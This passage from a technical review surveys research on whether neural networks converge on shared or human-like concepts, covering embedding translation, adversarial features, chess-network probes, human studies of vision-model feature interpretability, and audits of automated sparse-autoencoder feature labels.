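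Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether agreement with vision models keeps rising as language models improve. Agreement levelled off among recent models when the team measured improvement with reasoning and knowledge tests, but the upward trend partly continued when they used older tests of text prediction and common sense. The team kept the vision models fixed, which may have limited the agreement scores, though they saw the same levelling off with all four sizes of one vision model.

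Two later papers disagree about whether a new measure shows agreement across the whole collection of items. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) examined the shortest network of links that joins all the items. After Gröger and colleagues' correction, better models still agreed more on which items were linked, but the trend flattened when the links also had to be of similar length. You and colleagues took the shared links as evidence of agreement across the whole collection. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one.

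Shi, Han and colleagues also showed that the correction can itself cause problems when researchers apply it to the best of many layer pairs. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend across language models kept its original direction after correction. It is therefore still unclear whether overall layouts converge. There is much firmer evidence that models trained on pictures and models trained on text group broadly the same things together.

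It is less clear what such agreement implies about concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation-based measures cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem, which is how to tell whether an internal state stands for one thing or for anything that triggers it. For example, a direction that represents trees and a direction that represents whatever people take to be trees would have almost the same neighbours. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues never make clear what models are converging on, since a probability distribution over events is not a representation. This objection to the metaphysics is fair, but it matters less for interpretability.

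### Translation without paired examples

A more demanding test is to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of matching pairs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn a passage of text into a single embedding. They took a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another. They then trained a translator to meet three main conditions:

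- A second network, trained to spot fakes, should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- Translating an embedding into the other space and back should return the original.
- Passages that are similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

The translator was trained without matched pairs of embeddings, so it could rely only on the shape of the two collections. The team then translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. For every pair of text-only models in the main test, the closest candidate was right at least 82% of the time, and for some pairs it was right up to 100% of the time. A few of the perfect scores mean little, because models built on the same base network matched almost perfectly without translation. But the translator also scored between 82% and 100% for models with different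 base networks, where untranslated embeddings matched about 0% of the time.

It did worse on medical records and with CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text. On medical records, accuracy for models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, it ranged from 0% to 72%.

These results partly answer the worry that the natural latents theorem allows translations between concepts to be arbitrarily complex. A fairly ordinary network learned the translation, and the translated embeddings kept enough meaning for Jha and colleagues to extract information about as many as 80% of a set of company emails from them alone. But the network translated between models trained on human text, not between a model and a person. If two models shared a concept that humans couldn't recognise, the network could translate it without anyone noticing.

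### Patterns people cannot see

Image classifiers can agree with each other on something that people miss. An adversarial example is an image with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes often exploit patterns that help to classify ordinary images, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as glitches.

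For this argument, a feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image $x$, scaled to have an average of zero. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

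$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Ordinary training selects for features that predict the label, whether or not they are robust, so it gives ears and tails no advantage over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

The main experiment had four steps:

1. Take an ordinary training image, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as "cat".
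2. Change the image very slightly so that a standard classifier calls it a cat. It still looks like a dog to a person.
3. Label it "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new classifier on these images and test it on ordinary, unaltered ones with their correct labels.

To a person, the training images look mislabelled and useless for learning. The new classifier still did well on the ordinary test images. It can only have learned from the tiny changes, so these must have contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another because both have learned the same patterns, which people cannot see. A high similarity score between two such models would partly reflect features that no person uses.

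Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that if researchers force explanations of a standard classifier to look meaningful to people, they hide features that the classifier relies on. This is a direct objection to the human-interpretable standard, and it applies even to models without superhuman ability.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose. If so, the classifier is using a familiar concept but needs to see much less of it than a person would. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns are not really useful, because they do not support good general-purpose representations by themselves. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use such patterns from those that instead exploit blind spots in one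 particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that the second kind could exist.

None of this refutes the original result, since the second classifier had to learn from something. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the result to medical images, where a pattern that doctors cannot see could affect a diagnosis. The dispute is mostly about how much these patterns matter outside the task the classifier was trained on. These patterns seem to be the best-established examples of features that people cannot recognise, and they come from ordinary models.

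### Comparing models with people directly

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

The team grouped each model's embeddings into clusters and compared these with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. Size made little difference. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. The results for everyday nouns gave little support to Olah's curve, on which concepts become more human-like as weak models improve. Most of the match may come from simple statistics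 about which words occur together, since word embeddings from the early 2010s did about as well.

The models did much worse on typicality. The team measured how close the embedding of "robin" was to that of "bird" and compared this with human ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2, although BERT reached 0.38. This looks like the pattern in the vision and language comparisons, where systems share broad categories but differ on details within them.

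The typicality test is fairly crude, though. The main figures come from embeddings at the input layer, before the model has done any processing. A model could represent the fact that robins are typical birds somewhere other than in the distance between the embeddings for "robin" and "bird". Shani and colleagues also report that the models' clusters score better than human categories on a combined measure of simplicity and tightness, and infer that models compress more than people do. The clustering method seems to partly guarantee that result, because it looks for tight groups in the model's own embeddings.

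A model's answers can be closer to human judgement than its internal geometry is. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's direct judgements of sentences matched people's quite well, but the match was weaker when the comparison used the pattern of similarities among sentences. For sarcasm and Gen Z slang, the correlations between the human and model patterns ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 in the second of two studies, below the agreement between people. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares 77 models with people on a simpler task, picking the two most similar of three items. It finds points where similarity to people and performance on standard tests diverge.

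All these methods assume that human concepts have something like a fixed geometry. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's evidence against this. People's judgements of similarity depend on context, and they may judge A to be more like B than B is like A, whereas an ordinary distance is the same in both directions. Part of the measured gap between models and people may therefore come from the methods used to compare them.

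### Human concepts in chess networks

AlphaZero is a better test than any language model because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes for a wide range of human chess concepts, from passed pawns to king safety, at every block of layers and at many points during training.

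Probes could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. They often did better on the activations than on the raw board, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant and not just copied the position. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluation depended mainly on material (the pieces each side had left). King safety and mobility became important later. This is good evidence that human players and a superhuman program can arrive at similar concepts independently, at least in a game whose rules people invented.

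McGrath and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. The probes usually recovered the concepts incompletely, and their results are correlational, so they don't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts to choose moves. The study also tested mainly for concepts that people already had. Schut and colleagues later found features in AlphaZero's games that human games lack.

A more recent paper, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), seems to point the other way. It studies a chess-playing transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network has 270 million weights and 18 layers, and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The team probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). The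 best type of probe was about 80–85% accurate for well-defined concepts in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50–65%. The team concluded that the network represents chess in a human-like way in its early layers and in an alien way in its late ones.

The fall in probe accuracy is large, and Lomasov and colleagues found it with three types of probe. By layer 15, accuracy for some concepts was close to the 50% expected by chance. But a failed probe does not show what the network is representing instead. The final layers have to produce a move, so once the network has used the information that a knight has a good outpost, it may not need to keep it. Two of the three probes also read only the activations at the position where the network scores a move, which is where a specialisation in choosing moves would show most. Lomasov and colleagues say that deeper layers are optimised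 purely for predicting moves, and that explains the fall without any alien concepts.

The high early scores may also mean less than they seem to. Layer 2 is close to the raw board, so a probe there might succeed by reading where the pieces stand. The third type of probe, which read the whole sequence, was the least accurate throughout. It took about 80,000 numbers as input for each position and was trained on at most 1,500 standard positions.

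Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. They report that accuracy fell by 10–20% and infer that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the falls in their own table range from about 1 to 12 percentage points. Many of these differences could be noise, because each concept had only 40 positive and 40 negative Chess960 cases, which gives an accuracy of 60% a standard error of about 5 points. The network also plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, so human concepts were, if anything, easier to detect in it where it played better.

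The biggest problem is that the study does not vary capability. Layers 2 and 15 belong to the same network, and depth within a network is different from strength at chess. To show that stronger play brings stranger concepts, researchers would have to compare weaker and stronger networks, or the same network at different points in its training. McGrath and colleagues did the latter. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), they found that the "bishop pair", the advantage of having both bishops, was clearest in AlphaZero very late in training and in its middle to late layers. Under the alien reading, it should have been clearest early in training and in the early layers.

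A better test of late layers would identify what they do contain. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) breaks down the calculations of Leela Chess Zero, another strong chess network, into sparse features. Its detailed case study finds tactical considerations that people can understand, and checks them by intervening on the network. One case study can't rule out concepts elsewhere in Leela that people wouldn't recognise, but it shows that calculations in a very strong chess network can be hard to read with a simple probe and still make sense to a chess player.

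## Experiments in which people interpret features

Probes can show that a network's activations contain a human concept, but not whether people would recognise the features researchers find there. Researchers can test this directly by showing people a feature and measuring how well they understand it. One method comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people respond to controlled stimuli. Participants make many quick judgements about chosen images, and researchers evaluate an explanation by the participants' accuracy instead of by their own impression that it makes sense.

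### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the trial that later studies adapted. Each trial concerns one unit of an image classifier, meaning a neuron or a group of neurons that apply the same filter to different parts of an image. One side of the screen shows nine images that activate the unit strongly, and the other shows nine that activate it weakly. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appear between them, and the participant has to pick the one that activates the unit strongly.

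Suppose the strong examples all contain stripes and the weak ones all show plain skies. If the new photographs show a zebra and a lake, the zebra is the obvious choice, though a random guess would be right 50% of the time. The participant never has to name what the unit responds to, so the trial measures simulatability rather than the ability to name the concept.

The team tested InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), the classifier that Olah had found more interpretable than AlexNet. Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images, which a computer generates to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Without examples, they were close to chance. Participants scored only slightly higher on units that researchers had singled out as especially clear than on random ones, which makes it less likely, at least for this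 network, that published examples are unrepresentative. In a second experiment, experts did about as well as laypeople.

These figures are close to the best that people could do, because the team deliberately used the most extreme photographs. Participants also seem not to have always relied on an understanding of the unit. Three of them said that the weakly activating images had played an important role in their decisions, and Borowski and colleagues admitted that correct answers often surprised them, for reasons they could not explain.

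### No benefit from scale

Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have more neurons and so less need for superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on 767 units from nine classifiers. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. About 30 of the more than 1,900 participants judged each unit.

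When shown photographs as examples, people scored around 80% on every model. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, and two of the most recent designs did worse. Models that classified images more accurately, or whose decisions were more like people's, were no easier to interpret. These results don't support the rising part of Olah's curve.

The team also ran a harder version of the trial for two of the models. They kept the same examples but chose new photographs from around the 99th percentile of each unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell steeply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to interpret in the original trial were not reliably easy in the harder one. Similarly, the Golden Gate Bridge feature's label fits its strongest activations but few of the others.

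Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder trial is fair because each unit's activations tail off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top that might represent something different. But a unit whose activations tail off smoothly may still respond to different things at different strengths. Participants may have understood the examples and failed because the examples left out much of what the unit does.

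### An automatic substitute for participants

Testing every unit of even one network on people is expensive. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that other researchers had trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q,E^+)$ be the average similarity between a new photograph $q$ and the strong examples, and $s(q,E^-)$ its average similarity to the weak ones. The difference

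$$D(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

is large when the photograph looks like the strong examples. If $q^+$ is the photograph that activates the unit strongly and $q^-$ is the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[D(q^+) - D(q^-)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how confident the choices are. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

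The scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual units. Because of random variation in the human data, even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82. The team then picked the units that the measure rated easiest and hardest in two networks, and tested them on 236 new participants. People did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest.

The team then scored more than 70 million units from 835 models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. GoogLeNet scored highest. Much of the difference between models came from how many of their units were close to uninterpretable. More accurate classifiers were less interpretable on average, with a correlation of −0.5 to −0.6.

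The same thing happened within a single network during training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as its accuracy kept rising. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. Even with random weights, before training, the score was above chance, apparently because many units responded to colour. A high score therefore shows that a unit's response is easy to predict, but the unit may still represent nothing useful.

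The measure also works well partly because its task closely resembles the human one. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared other automatic measures of how interpretable SAE features are in vision models. The established measures did not agree with one another or with a score based on a language model's descriptions of the features.

### The baseline problem

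In the invented trial with the zebra and the lake, a participant could choose the zebra without noticing the stripes, because the lake looks like the plain skies. To check how much this shortcut matters, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the trials for two of the nine models from 2023, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images reveal almost nothing about the unit, so anyone who relied on understanding it should have scored 50%.

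People scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32. Both results are clearly above chance, and the shortcut evidently helps more with one model than with the other. This matters because the original scores were only three points apart:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain from informative examples | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
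| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the baseline from the original score, which reverses the ranking and puts ViT-B/32 ahead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise defines the usefulness of an explanation as accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it.

Subtraction is not the only reasonable correction, though. ResNet-50 started from a higher baseline, so it had less room to improve. Suppose people understand a fraction $u$ of the trials and always get those right, and otherwise do only as well as the baseline $b$. Their score is then $u + (1-u)b$, which gives

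$$u = \frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b}.$$

The ratio is nearly equal for the two models, at 23/40 = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 56.9% for ViT-B/32. The control therefore removes the evidence that ResNet-50 is more interpretable, but does not firmly establish that it is less so.

The choice of baseline also matters. Borowski and colleagues found accuracy close to chance without examples, but they had removed the weak examples as well as the strong ones, and the shortcut depends on the weak ones.

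The automatic measure has the same problem. If both new photographs resemble the strong examples equally, those terms cancel, and

$$D(q^+) - D(q^-) = s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-).$$

This is positive whenever the weakly activating photograph looks more like the weak examples, so a unit can score above chance even if its strong examples explain nothing. The measure's close match with human scores does not rule out this problem, because people were taking the same shortcut. Nobody has measured the baselines of the other seven models from 2023 or the 835 from 2024. Small differences between models in either study are therefore hard to trust, although the shortcut cannot explain why accuracy fell so steeply in the harder trials.

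### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that give participants no wrong answer to rule out. They also tested SAE features instead of single neurons. An earlier paper by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), found that tests on neurons can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others.

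The new study compared six vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on images with category labels (supervised training). The other four, all about the same size as ViT-B, were foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone.

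To compare features with similar roles, the team took one image from each of 559 broad classes and picked the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction. Participants saw a synthetic image of the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it was active in each photograph. In the pointing task, they then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the describing task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

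A click's score depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that are cooler than the one clicked, and $p_\mu$ the share that are cooler than the map's average heat. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,p/p_\mu & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2pt] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

so a click on a spot of average heat scores 0.5 whatever the shape of the map. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but a random click actually averages $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$. If a feature is active in one small area and 80% of the pixels are cooler than average, random clicking earns only 0.35. The score is therefore slightly harsh on compact features when people guess.

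Descriptions received two scores. Plausibility is how well the description matches close-ups of the feature's nine photographs, according to CLIP, and unrelated descriptions average 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives each model's typical scores, with pointing scores multiplied by 100:

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
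|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | supervised | supervised | foundation | foundation | foundation | foundation |
| Pointing | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement. Using CLIP to judge descriptions of its own features is odd, but ViT-B still outscored all four when the team used six other models as judges.

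The size of the gap is less certain. When the team rescored the clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from about six points to about one, and DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S.

The new tasks may also have a baseline problem. Most of the photographs have one main object, so someone who ignored the explanation and clicked on that object would do well whenever the feature was active there. Features may be active on the main object more often in models that learned to name it. Colin and colleagues report no control for this strategy of clicking on the main object. Naming the main object can also earn a good plausibility score. In one of their examples, the description "stingray" scored at least 0.26 for a feature that they take to represent a stingray's bulging eyes.

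### Confidence without accuracy

People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but the model came last of the six on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Compared with ViT-B, people felt they understood DINOv2's features slightly better, but they were worse at predicting where the features would be active and less likely to describe them in the same way. The differences in confidence were small, and across the six models confidence was only weakly related to plausibility and agreement.

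This is a serious problem for the human-interpretable standard. Colin and colleagues point out that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a prime example of interpretability. A researcher who inspected them by eye could easily agree.

### Compact features and broad categories

Colin and colleagues looked for properties that might explain the differences between models. The best predictor was locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, they measured it as

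$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1},$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the pixel values and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a map of 100 pixels, heat spread evenly over 4 of them gives $(10-2)/9 \approx 0.89$, while heat spread evenly over 64 gives $(10-8)/9 \approx 0.22$.

Across the six models, locality correlated at 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense because a compact feature picks out a particular thing, such as an eye, while a diffuse one leaves people to guess what a large area has in common. The way random clicks are scored cannot explain the result, since it works against compact features. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored well above DINOv2 on pointing, so designers may be able to improve interpretability without making models less capable.

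The other predictor of interpretability was coarse agreement with human categories. One dataset records which objects people consider broadly similar, for example whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Models that matched these judgements more closely had more interpretable features, with correlations of about 0.85. A second dataset gave weaker correlations of 0.6 to 0.7, which were not statistically significant. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, did not predict interpretability. People may therefore be able to interpret features with unfamiliar details as long as the model groups things roughly as they do.

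Both findings need testing on more models. The team compared nine properties with three measures of interpretability across six models, so a few strong correlations could have arisen by chance. Locality and coarse agreement may also be correlated with each other, in which case six models are too few to separate their effects.

### Interpretability and capability

Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability. They compared the human scores with each model's performance on three tasks: naming the object in a photograph, labelling each region with the kind of object it contains (segmentation), and identifying which regions belong to the same individual object (grouping).

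| Correlation with | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with six models a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. Even −0.77 falls short (p = 0.072). Rough 95% confidence intervals run from −0.97 to 0.11 for the correlation of −0.77, and from −0.93 to 0.54 for the correlation of −0.48. The data are therefore compatible with both no relation and a strong negative one.

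All six correlations for naming and segmentation are negative, as was the correlation across 835 models in 2024. The 2024 result has the baseline problem and concerns single units, but it does not depend on a handful of models. Together, the studies make a moderate negative relation more likely than no relation, at least for naming objects.

That would not show that greater ability makes features less interpretable. In the 2026 study, the foundation models named objects more accurately but were also trained differently, so their training could explain both their higher accuracy and their less interpretable features. Accuracy does not fully explain the results, because DINOv2 and SigLIP named objects about as well as CLIP but scored about eight points lower on pointing.

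Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may owe part of their success to "superhuman" features that people cannot easily understand, but the experiment does not show this. Participants spent less than half a minute on each feature, and a feature that is hard to grasp in that time might be easy to learn with a good teacher, or might be an ordinary mixture of an object and its background. The models are also small, at roughly 90 million weights each, and Colin and colleagues leave open whether the gap would persist in larger ones.

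### Comparable tests on language models

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports the closest equivalent for language models. It covered 56 SAE features from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million weights. In each trial, four of five short passages activated the feature, and the task was to identify the one that did not. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

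People picked the intruder out of five passages 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the other four passages came from the strongest tenth of the feature's activations. They succeeded more than 80% of the time for a third of the features, and less than 30% of the time for one in seven. Most of these features were therefore at least partly recognisable, even without a label.

However, the only human subjects were the authors, who knew how the test worked. The highlighting may also have helped them. It marked the tokens that activated the feature in the four genuine passages, and the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. Some features are active on several neighbouring tokens, so someone could spot an intruder by its scattered highlighting without knowing what the feature meant.

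Other human studies of language models address different questions. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), paid workers described features and rated their interpretability from 0 to 100. They rated SAE features well above neurons, but the DINOv2 results show that such impressions can differ greatly from accuracy. A common mistake was to label features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlook grammar, such as "plural nouns". *Semantic Regexes* (2025) examines how the format of a description affects people's understanding of features in GPT-2, an early language model. It uses only features that already had accurate descriptions, which excludes those that people would be least likely to recognise.

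None of these experiments compares weaker language models with stronger ones, although Zimmermann and colleagues made that comparison for image classifiers. SmolLM2 is also much closer in size to Colin and colleagues' image models than to current commercial language models.

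## Audits of automatic descriptions of language-model features

Experiments with people are far too slow for the largest dictionaries, which hold tens of millions of features. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels, and usually to test them too.

### How a label gets its score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and record how active the feature is on each token.
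2. Show a language model, the explainer, the passages that activate the feature most strongly. It writes a label.
3. Give a second language model, the scorer, the label and some new passages without their activations. It predicts how active the feature is on each token, for example from 0 to 10.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

This is a test of simulatability with a model in place of the human participant. The comparison in step 4 is usually a correlation. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $p_t$ is the prediction, and bars mark averages, the score is

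$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(p_t-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2}},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for useless ones. Here is an invented case with one short sentence and two possible labels:

| | The | old | ferry | left | the | harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Prediction from "boats and the sea" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
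| Prediction from "boats" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "boats and the sea", the average activation is 2 and the average prediction is 3. The numerator is 54 and the denominator is $\sqrt{48}\times\sqrt{108} = 72$, so the label scores 0.75. The score is below 1 mainly because the scorer predicted that "harbour" would activate the feature as strongly as "ferry". The narrower label "boats" scores 0.95.

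Two other tests, detection and fuzzing, need less compute and give the scorer a simpler task. In detection, the scorer decides only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. Detection could not distinguish between the two labels on this sentence, because both correctly imply that the feature is active somewhere in it.

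### Scores from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI researchers introduced the loop in 2023, using GPT-4 to write and test labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. Many of the others probably responded to several unrelated things, which no short label could cover. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) repeat the OpenAI team's original caveat that a label can score well by describing something that merely tends to occur alongside whatever the neuron responds to. Such a label may fail on different text.

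SAE features get much better scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 0.90 for one of the best current designs, trained on Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion weights. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 random features from up to 15 passages each. A second copy then judged 100 new passages per feature, half of which activated the feature.

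The 0.90 is the share of yes-or-no answers that were correct, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.8, which is a correlation. Guessing would score 0.5 on the first measure and about 0 on the second. The test is also lenient towards labels that are too broad, because the 50 non-activating passages are chosen at random. Suppose a feature responds only to fractions but is labelled "mathematics". If one random passage in 25 contains mathematics, the scorer will wrongly accept about two of the 50, and the label will score about 0.98.

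Scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices about the labelling pipeline account for most of the variation in scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines regularities in the test data that a scorer could exploit without using the label. Its control is a small scorer trained with the label left blank, so any success comes from the passages alone. This control serves the same purpose as the uninformative examples that Colin and colleagues showed to people.

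### Labels for random networks

A more basic check is to label the features of a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the finished models and on several versions with random weights. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

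In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In another control, the team fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, and the scores fell almost to chance, so the test can detect a complete absence of structure. It distinguished trained from random networks better in the smallest models, which is consistent with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model.

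Labels for features of random networks can be accurate. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that word and correctly label it "the word 'tree'". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those features represent something more abstract than single words.

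A dictionary's average score is weak evidence of whether the network has learned human concepts, because some of the score comes from the human-written text, which is full of recognisable units. A fairer measure would compare features of similar complexity and count only the improvement over a random network.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. In one version, they started each direction at a random value and kept it close to that value throughout training. The labels for these features still scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

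That result is less damaging than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, this leaves a lot of room for learning. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when a feature is active, which is what a label describes. The version with a random, frozen encoder is therefore the most relevant to labels, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Training does seem to produce features that are easier to label, but even the 30% shows that a label can score well when the feature's pattern of activity is largely due to chance.

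### Different seeds and sizes

If an SAE finds the features that a network really uses, retraining it should produce the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder directions and between their decoder directions.

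By this measure, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the others. Longer training and an older SAE design each increased the overlap, so some of the disagreement comes from the method rather than the language model.

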